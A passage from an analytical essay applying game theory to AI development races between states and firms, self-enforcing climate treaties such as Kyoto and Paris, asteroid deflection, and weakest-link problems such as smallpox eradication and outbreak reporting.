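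So the outcome depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is and how much it fears coming second. They will hold back only if both hold the reassuring beliefs. If A believes the second row and B believes the first, B will race whatever A does. A knows this and will race too, because 28 is better than 24.

A concern with relative gains can undo this coordination game too. Racing alone in the second row brings a lead of 36 points, so a country that values each point of lead at more than about 0.18 points of its own payoff will race even against a careful rival. The lead is so large that even a mild concern with relative gains is enough to make a country race, although Snidal thought such gains mattered much less where the original game was not a prisoner's dilemma.

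### What the models add

The example fixes the risks in advance and allows only two levels of care. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each competitor chooses how much safety to give up. The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

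Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team also runs an extra risk *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety, while a higher *µ* means more, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

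When all the competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader has to consider how much safety the runner-up would give up to overtake it. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by dropping to just under 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly 20 percent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can remove that temptation only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

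With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information increases the danger in the first two rows. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, and a weak team seldom wins. If capabilities are public, even two strong teams will cut corners when they find they are closely matched. But public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and skill counts for little. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to come first.

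This result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption in a model of two states, where the chance of winning rises gradually with a state's lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time; at 6 it wins 65 percent of the time, and at 50 more than 99 percent. Races generally become more dangerous as decisiveness rises, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

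This changes how information affects risk. Learning the truth about a rival can show two states that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they take less care over safety. The second effect is stronger only when decisiveness is high. In the paper's main example, where enmity is high, public information is riskier than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. The paper also finds that a race is more dangerous when the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each state then controls less of the danger and has less reason to take precautions.

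One of the historical cases they offer is stronger than the other. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can drive a race, and accurate information would probably have calmed the Americans. There is weaker evidence for the opposite danger, that accurate information can lead a state to sacrifice safety. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States hurried to launch its own and succeeded within four months, after a failed attempt in December. But a failed satellite launch endangers almost nobody,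 so the episode is better evidence that the United States hurried than that it sacrificed safety.

### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies knowledge of whether a rival has stopped, which is different from knowledge of how advanced it is. The paper starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

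In the model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that destroys both firms' profits. If its rival has stopped, a firm should continue as long as a little more progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the added risk begins to outweigh the gain. Either can stop there, knowing that the other will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

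This chain breaks if each firm is too slow to detect that the other has stopped. Neither then expects its restraint to be returned in time, and racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. In a setting where both would rather stop at once, low trust always leads to disaster, while high trust makes an endless race between two rational firms very unlikely. At middling trust either outcome is possible, and quicker detection can at first do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

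According to the paper, the model may also apply to the United States and China. The fit is loose, since a government can restart a programme it has stopped. But the model helps explain why two parties who sincerely prefer a joint halt may never begin one.

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested ordinary people instead. They paired 338 participants to play a race game. It lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

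The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that cautious people would make fewer unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Instead, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the statistical support for this was patchy. The team found these patterns only after its planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them. The experiment also differed from a global catastrophe in that a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, and not the rival. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that warnings about danger will slow a race if each side keeps seeing the other pull ahead.

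### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a government has a reason to race for superintelligence only if the first to own it would gain a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this. But the same conditions also make racing dangerous. A rival that knows about the advantage would have strong reasons to interfere. It can steal the results and keep pace if its spying works, and may attack before the project is finished if it doesn't. A decisive advantage also probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, which would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. If the project succeeds, the few people in charge of it gain as much power over their own country as over foreign ones.

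Rendall and colleagues make a similar case in 2026 but assess the danger of war more carefully. They doubt that either China or the United States would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over software that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They also point out that at most one country can win the race, and it may not be the one that started it.

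Racing can still be rational for some governments, as Katzke and Futerman show with their own example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It will then go ahead, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent would reverse the decision. So their conclusion that the race is a coordination game depends on how bad defeat would be and how likely the rival is to go ahead.

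In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much worse than defeat a catastrophe has to be for states to pause rather than race. In their model, each of two states chooses whether to pause or race. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the technology, and pausing removes that risk. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −*C*, and in the harshest version a safe defeat is worth 0. Each state's chance of winning depends on its lead, how uncertain the technology is, and how much speed it gains by racing.

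If two states are equal and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low, the model predicts that each will race even if the other pauses when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a coordination game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers those thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage. A government that thinks foreign domination is as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0, so in this model it races. The model leaves out war, and adding the risk of an attack would make racing less attractive.

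Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what a state would give up. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration promised to remove regulatory barriers to win the race.

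### The case for a careful leader

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* draws the opposite conclusion from the same dangers. He argues that if the United States is far enough ahead, it can use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race models give him some support, since in the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a large enough advantage can be completely safe without losing the race.

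Gan warns that restraint by one country alone could raise the global risk of catastrophe. In his simulation, the follower is six months behind the leader and relies partly on ideas that spread from it. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on risk in the leading country makes that country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the global risk. The limit slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. Gan took several inputs from a published scenario, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the simulation shows that this result is possible but not that it is likely. How long a leader could safely pause is a separate question that depends on how fast the follower can catch up.

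But a lead also has drawbacks, because a follower that hates the prospect of defeat may gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when a state that has fallen behind will use a technology before making it safe. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues support the same conclusion. When *C* is 2, two equal states are in a coordination game where both could agree to pause. If one of them has a lead that would win 88 percent of evenly run races, it pauses whatever the follower does. But the follower races even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. The lead makes a stable joint pause impossible unless something makes the follower fear catastrophe more or defeat less.

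Rendall and colleagues also raise practical objections. Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence first and then to accept American terms. It also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that an American monopoly could not protect Americans from a dictator of their own.

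The careful-leader argument therefore gives a country good reason not to stop alone while its rival speeds ahead. It is a much weaker reason to speed up, because doing so can provoke the rival to hurry more, and the rival's haste is why a lead seemed necessary. In Gan's own model, both countries gain from a joint pause, provided each can detect cheating in time to respond.

### Are the United States and China in the same race?

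American officials often describe AI as a race, but the government does not consistently act as if it were in one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet the government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the world.

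There is even less evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in lighter regulation. But in 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Although this is a company's plan, the Chinese government could take it over, and any secret state programmes would leave few public traces.

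The two governments may also differ in whether they aim to be first to superintelligence or to spread useful AI through their factories, hospitals and armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the second aim, a broad technological advantage, as the main American goal at the end of 2024. If AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, a country slightly behind the frontier can still do well. In the worked example, following would then be worth closer to 80 than to 40, and a government that took the risks seriously would have little reason to hurry.

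Each government has to guess what the other is trying to gain, and secrecy makes this difficult. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American account of the rivalry becomes widely accepted, even if that account is wrong today. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles he did not have led the United States to build up its arsenal within a few years.

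## Why treaties open to every country tend to ask little

Two powers can end a race between them by striking a bargain, but climate change is harder to settle that way because warming depends on the emissions of nearly two hundred countries. A tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany keeps out of the air protects Kenya as much as a tonne that Kenya keeps out. Each government can therefore benefit from other countries' cuts without contributing its share, which economists call free riding.

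Since nobody can force a state to sign a climate treaty, the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer joining and keeping it to staying outside. Economists have calculated that, under the simplest assumptions, three countries would do so, whether the world has ten countries or two hundred.

### Three members out of ten

Suppose that all countries are identical and that protection is the sum of their efforts. Each unit of effort gives every country a benefit *b*. A country that makes an effort *q* gives up benefits worth *cq*²/2, so each extra unit requires a larger sacrifice than the last, roughly *cq*. A country outside the treaty considers only its own benefit, so it stops when *cq* reaches *b* and supplies *b*/*c*. The *k* members of the treaty choose their efforts jointly and count the benefit to all of them, so each stops when *cq* reaches *kb* and supplies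 *kb*/*c*.

With ten countries and *b* and *c* both equal to 1, an outsider supplies 1 unit and a member supplies *k*. Without a treaty, the total is 10 units and each country gets 10 minus a cost of 0.5, or 9.5. If all ten join, each supplies 10 units and gets 100 minus a cost of 50, or 50.

| Members | Total effort | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
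| 0 | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A fourth member gets 14 by staying and 15.5 by leaving, so it leaves. When one of *k* members leaves, it cuts its own effort from *k* to 1, and each of the other *k* − 1 members cuts its effort by 1 because it has one country fewer to consider. The leaver loses 2(*k* − 1) units of protection and saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs. Staying is worthwhile only if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, so a treaty cannot keep more than three members. The limit is the same for other values of *b* and *c*, because they multiply both the loss and the saving by *b*²/*c*.

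Harstad (2024) derives the same limit for emissions cuts in *On International Cooperation*. He notes that the third member does equally well by staying or leaving, so a treaty of two is also possible.

A treaty with three members raises the combined payoff of the ten countries from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500. In a world of a hundred such countries, a three-member treaty would raise the typical country's payoff from 99.5 to about 105, while full cooperation would raise it to 5,000. Two different models in the economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) similarly suggested that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

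### What the number depends on

The limit of three comes from the way costs rise in this example. Suppose instead that each of the ten countries makes either one fixed contribution or none, and that a contribution costs the country making it 7.5 and is worth 1 to every country. Eight members are then enough to make contributing worthwhile for the group. If one left, the other seven would each get 7 at a cost of 7.5, so they would stop contributing. Each of the eight therefore stays, because leaving would end the treaty.

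| Cost of contributing | Members a treaty can hold | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten countries take part only in the last row, where the treaty is hardly worth having. Barrett (1997) proves a general version of this in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. Full cooperation can fail with three countries or succeed with two hundred, depending on the problem, but nearly all the world's countries will cooperate fully only when the total gain is small.

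Barrett's argument also implies that countries may not carry out threats to punish cheating. The threat to stop cooperating if anyone cheats can restrain two patient rivals, and in principle it works for any number of countries. But suppose ten countries contribute at a cost of 1.5 each and one drops out. The other nine still get 7.5 each if they carry on and nothing if they stop, so they would rather overlook the defection, and the defector knows it. The more countries there are, the more the others lose by carrying out the threat.

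Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, think economists have taken this pessimism too far. They prove that a stable treaty can have at most three members if each unit of protection is worth the same and the cost of an extra unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. If that cost levels off, a stable treaty can be any size. For example, a country might make its first cuts by switching from coal to gas, then use solar power to cut much more at only a slightly higher cost per unit. One more member can then prompt all the others to do far more, and one departure can make them do far less, so each country has more to lose by leaving.

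It is hard to say which shape real costs have, and they change with technology. Karp and Simon cite laboratory experiments that moderately support the prediction of low participation, but only in the simplest version of the game.

Real countries also differ greatly. Suppose a large country gains 4 from each unit of effort by either country, a small one gains 1, and their costs are the same as before. Acting alone, they supply 4 units and 1 unit. If they maximise their joint gain, each supplies 5. The large country ends up 15.5 better off, but the small one ends up 7 worse off because its costs rise by 12 and its benefits by only 5. It will join only if the large country pays it at least 7.

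Harstad's survey of the research finds that differences between countries often reduce the number that join a treaty, and that payments can increase it. But payments can also backfire, because a country that hopes to be paid for joining has a reason to hold out. Governments seldom have the cash ready, and voters dislike sending it abroad.

### Ways to hold more countries

Harstad and Marco Battaglini found another way a treaty might grow, which depends on how long it lasts. Climate treaties usually limit emissions and leave each government to decide how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next round of talks the others will press it to accept a tighter limit. Governments foresee this and invest little when new talks are near. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is a disadvantage of short treaties.

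Now suppose a country the others expected to join stays out. The others can sign a long treaty without it, or a short one in the hope that it will join next time. Under a short treaty, they invest less and emit more, which also harms the absent country, so staying out is less attractive than in the first example.

How much this helps depends on how fast the cost of clean technology rises compared with the cost of using less energy. If governments value each period at 90 percent of the one before, Harstad's formulas allow 3 members when that ratio is 10, 4 when it is 2, and 21 when it is 1. The result holds only if the remaining members prefer to wait for the missing country, and a treaty that fixed investment as well as emissions would have only three members. When Thomas Eichner and Gilbert Kollenbach changed the order of decisions so that short treaties caused no hold-up, coalitions were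 small again.

Foresight might also help larger treaties survive. In the first example, a member of a treaty of five gets 17.5. If it leaves, four members remain, and because a treaty of four is unstable, another will leave. The first country to leave then gets 15.5 outside a treaty of three, which is less than it had as a member. By the same reasoning, a treaty of eight is stable, as are treaties of thirteen and twenty in worlds with more countries. This assumes that countries cannot rejoin and that each government expects its departure to set off others.

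A less speculative possibility is several treaties at once. Three separate groups of three countries, plus the one country left outside, would supply 28 units in total, compared with 16 under a single treaty of three. No member would gain by leaving its group. Most theories allow only one climate coalition, an assumption Harstad considers unreasonable.

### Deep and narrow, or broad and shallow

Negotiators can also attract more members by asking less of them. Suppose a treaty's *k* members count only a share *w* of the benefit their efforts bring to one another. If *b* and *c* equal 1, each member then supplies 1 + *w*(*k* − 1) units. Harstad shows that such a treaty can hold up to 1 + 2/*w* members.

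| Share of each other's benefit that members count | Most members possible | Effort per member | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Half | 5 | 3 | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| Two-ninths | 10 | 3 | 25.5 | – |

In this example, lowering a treaty's ambition does not reduce each member's effort, which is the same in every row, and the least ambitious treaty has the most members. That treaty is still shallow, because ten countries that took full account of each other's interests would each supply 10 units and get 50.

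A deep treaty can be better than a shallow one if enough countries will join whatever it requires. Harstad's example is the European Union, whose members cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the others join. If six of the ten countries are committed, a deep treaty among them gives the world a total of 290, compared with 255 from the shallow treaty of all ten. With only five committed, the deep treaty gives 235, so the shallow one is better.

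Asking less also makes a treaty easier to keep, so the common observation that states honour most of their agreements does not show that those agreements achieve much. Barrett quotes George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued in 1996 that compliance is high because states avoid deep commitments, which would be burdensome to enforce. A government can keep all its promises and still free ride, because no norm of international law obliges it to make promises.

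### From Kyoto to Paris

The two main climate agreements are rough examples of each kind. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 industrialised countries accepted legally binding limits on their emissions, at first for 2008 to 2012. The protocol set no limits for China or India. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada found its target too costly and withdrew in 2011, and Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. None of them was penalised.

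Thirty-seven countries is many more than three, and real treaties often have more members than the models predict. But the figure makes Kyoto look more demanding than it was, because far fewer governments separately chose to accept a costly limit. The countries of the European Union negotiated as a bloc, and Russia and Ukraine had limits far above their actual emissions because their heavy industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union.

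Barrett pointed out in 1998 that Kyoto had nothing to deter free riders, whereas the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The next agreement, the Paris Agreement of 2015, did not add a deterrent. Each government decides for itself how much to cut its emissions, reports on its progress, and makes a new pledge every five years. The pledges are not legally binding. In return for giving up binding limits, the negotiators got nearly every country to join.

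Harstad argues that a government free to set its own pledge may promise slightly more than it would have done anyway. If it is unsure whether the others will accept the deal, a slightly better pledge reduces the risk that the deal will fail, and each improvement makes the deal more worth saving. He expects the result to lie between no treaty and full cooperation.

The latest figures are closer to the lower end. The UN's climate secretariat added up the pledges of 154 countries, which produce 71 percent of global emissions. According to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), the pledges would reduce global emissions by 6 percent between 2019 and 2035, or 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets. Keeping warming below 2°C requires a cut of about 37 percent by 2035, and a reasonable chance of limiting it to 1.5°C requires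 60 percent.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in its October 2026 report that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming, at least temporarily, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). On the best path still open, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then fall. That requires emissions to drop 45 percent by 2035 from their 2025 level, which was equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent. In 2035, emissions would then be 16 billion tonnes above the best path and 6 billion tonnes above one that stays below 2°C, according to UNEP's text as reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

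UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments keep all their pledges, and 2.8°C under current policies. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, estimates 2.6°C and 2.7°C respectively, and finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years. The small difference between the two scenarios suggests that the pledges commit governments to little more than they are already doing.

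Defenders of the Paris Agreement instead compare current warming projections with those made before it. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 talks in Turkey, says that the agreement "is working", because some projections before 2015 had warming above 4°C. The projections have improved, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the treaty caused. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and a government may build them just because they are cheap. In the model, halving *c* leaves the size of the treaty unchanged but doubles every country's effort, including the effort of countries outside it.

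### What the American withdrawals show

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026. It is due to leave the underlying 1992 UN climate convention in 2027, EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports.

The American withdrawal is already having a measurable effect. American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, which UNEP counts as 70 percent of the combined increase in countries whose emissions rose. In ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), Anne Olhoff, lead author of the UNEP report, estimates that the change in American policy will add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept their pledges. The 2026 projection is worse, which UNEP attributes partly to the American withdrawal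 and partly to revised estimates of past emissions.

The model explains why leaving was easy, since the United States keeps the benefit of everyone else's cuts and the agreement contains no sanction. But free riding doesn't explain the timing. The costs and benefits of climate policy for the country as a whole hardly changed between 2020, 2021 and 2026. The party in the White House did change, and the two parties disagree about whether the cuts are worth making at all. A treaty that deterred free riders would have made leaving less attractive, though perhaps not enough to stop a president who thought the whole effort was a mistake.

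Other countries have not followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, and by 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges. This is some comfort to supporters of broad agreements, since a treaty whose members do roughly what suits them can survive the loss of its most powerful member. If the treaty had required much more of its members, those that remained would have had reason to do less.

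### When one country can protect everyone

Free riding matters much less when protection depends on the largest single effort rather than the sum of all efforts. If an asteroid is heading for the Earth, one successful mission saves every country, and a second adds nothing. Suppose a mission costs 3 and is worth 5 to each of ten countries. A state capable of launching it will do so alone, because it still comes out 2 ahead. The other nine pay nothing, but every country is still protected.

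The United States has shown that the method can work. In September 2022 NASA, its space agency, crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and cut the time it takes to orbit a larger asteroid by about half an hour. An asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe would have several thousand times the mass of Dimorphos. Deflecting it might take a nuclear explosive, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to station in space. Still, a state that faced destruction would have strong reason to try, even without partners.

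The incentive is weaker for smaller asteroids. If the same mission were worth only 2 to each country, no state would pay 3 for it alone, even though the world would gain 20. Early in 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3 percent. It was big enough to destroy a city, and the places at risk lay in a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The United States, the only country that had ever deflected an asteroid, was outside that band. Later observations ruled out the impact before anyone had to decide who would pay for a mission.

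When one state can protect every country from a threat, it also decides for all of them whether to act. Pushing an asteroid off course moves its predicted point of impact gradually across the Earth's surface until the asteroid misses, so if a mission fell short, the asteroid could hit a different country from the one it first threatened. The countries along that path would want a say in whether to launch, but they have no means of stopping a state that goes ahead without them.

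## Outbreaks and other risks that one state can create for all

No state can protect the world from a new disease by itself, though one capable state can deflect an asteroid for all the others. A virus that escapes from a badly run laboratory, or spreads unnoticed from a market, can reach countries with excellent laboratories and hospitals. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the least careful country determines how safe everyone is.

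### Paying for the weakest link

Suppose ten countries face a danger of this kind, and each is only as protected as the least protected country. Each level of protection costs a country 1, and each level that all ten reach is worth 3 to every country, up to level 9. Nine countries want level 9, but the tenth can afford only level 3. The nine would gain nothing by going higher on their own, so they also stop at level 3, and each gets safety worth 9 for a cost of 3.

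Bringing the tenth country up to level 9 would cost 6 more. If others pay for that, and the nine raise their own protection to match, everyone gains:

| | Protection for all | Each country that pays for the tenth | Each rich country that does not | The tenth country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps | 3 | – | 6 | 6 |
| All nine share the bill | 9 | 17.3 | – | 24 |
| One pays the whole bill | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

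Even a country that pays the full cost ends up twice as well off as before. Free riding should therefore do less damage here than in climate policy, though each of the nine countries would still prefer that another one pay.

Help works in this example because the tenth government wants more protection than it can afford. Suppose instead that it could afford level 9 but stays at 3 because it does not want to admit foreign inspectors or reveal its mistakes. Giving it new laboratories would not change its mind. The other nine governments stand to gain 108 between them, so they could offer it a lot of money for its consent. But a government that knows this can hold out for most of the gain, and one that values secrecy above any payment will refuse.

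Threatening to cut off a country's aid is not very convincing, because an outbreak there would soon reach other countries. *What if states don't listen?* observes that governments can ignore the World Health Organization's guidance and still count on its help, since a virus that survives in one country can spread back to the rest. That is one reason the essay argues for limits on state sovereignty. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to act, because an unwilling government can claim that it lacks the money.

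### How the world got rid of smallpox

Eradicating a disease is a pure weakest-link problem, because it fails if any one country fails. Suppose each infected person infects five others when nobody is immune. The disease dies out in a country once more than four in five people are immune, because each case then causes fewer than one new case on average. If nine countries of equal size immunise 90 percent of their people and a tenth country of the same size immunises 50 percent, the average is 86 percent, which is above that threshold. But the disease still survives in the tenth country, and the other nine cannot safely stop vaccinating while it does.

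Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The Soviet Union made vaccination compulsory in 1919 and eliminated the disease at home by 1936, and many other developed countries had done the same by mid-century. By the time the global campaign began, almost all the victims lived in poor countries. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains that rich countries still stood to gain, because eradicating the disease everywhere would let them stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous.

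The WHO's members resolved to eradicate smallpox in 1959 but made slow progress until they intensified the campaign in 1967. Health workers then concentrated on finding each new case, isolating the patient, and vaccinating and quarantining the patient's contacts. This method, called ring vaccination, made the task much easier for the weakest countries, because a government that could not vaccinate four-fifths of its people could still stop the disease if it found the cases quickly. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980.

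The biology of smallpox made this possible. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* points out that the virus infected only humans, so it could not return from animals, and that it did not linger in people who had recovered. Patients were easy to recognise. One dose of vaccine gave lasting immunity and left a visible reaction, so even untrained staff could check that it had worked. *Vaccination in Islamic countries* notes that the vaccine also withstood heat, which mattered in places without refrigerators.

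The politics were favourable too. Vaccinators needed access to villages, not to military sites or state secrets, and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported the campaign during the Cold War. Most of the countries that still had smallpox lacked resources more than political will, so outside help could solve the problem.

Even so, the smallpox campaign nearly failed. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the benefits at more than 400 times the costs and finds that, in theory, free riding should not have been a problem. Yet the organisers struggled to raise the money, which Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* blames on free riding among the donors. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that it faced floods, wars, hundreds of thousands of refugees and an obstructive WHO bureaucracy, and says that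 "success hung in the balance on many occasions". Most other attempts at eradication have failed, and smallpox is still the only human disease that people have wiped out.

The United States and Russia could still undo the eradication of smallpox. Each keeps stocks of the virus in a single high-security laboratory, although the WHO's members called in 1996 for the remaining stocks to be destroyed by 1999.

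### Why governments hesitate to report an outbreak

When a disease is new, there is no vaccine to give the weakest country. Everyone's safety then depends on how soon the government that first detects the disease warns the others, but giving that warning can be expensive for its country.

Suppose a government discovers a cluster of unfamiliar infections. Reporting it will cost the country 10 in lost trade and tourism. If the government keeps quiet and the disease spreads, the delay will cost the country 40 and the rest of the world 400. Let *q* be the probability that the disease spreads. Silence then costs the country 40*q* on average, so the government does better to report only if *q* is above 25 percent. Counting everyone's losses, silence costs 440*q* on average, so the government should report if *q* is above about 2.3 percent. If *q* is between those figures, the government does better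 to keep quiet, even though reporting would reduce the world's total expected losses.

China hid the extent of the SARS outbreak for months in 2002 and 2003. The WHO's members responded by rewriting their rules on disease control, which now bind almost every country. The WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) give each state five years from joining, with up to four more in special circumstances, to develop the ability to detect and assess outbreaks. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that might become an international emergency, and then keep supplying details such as laboratory results and death counts.

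The Regulations also reduce what a government gains by staying silent. The WHO may act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or journalists, but must first ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must reply within 24 hours. If it declines the WHO's offer of help, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough. In the example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the news will leak, too late to stop the disease, and cause the same trade losses. Silence then saves the government only 2 on average, so the government does better to report once *q* is above 5 percent.

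A penalty for concealment would narrow the gap further, but the Regulations contain none. Villarreal (2022) lists this among the main criticisms of the system, along with its reliance on peer pressure. The WHO's recommendations during an emergency are not binding, and its staff cannot enter a country uninvited. Many states also lack the capacities they promised to build, as Bartolini (2020) describes in *Failure of Core Capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*. Aid could help those states, but it would do little to stop a government from hiding an outbreak it has detected.

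### Indonesia's grievance

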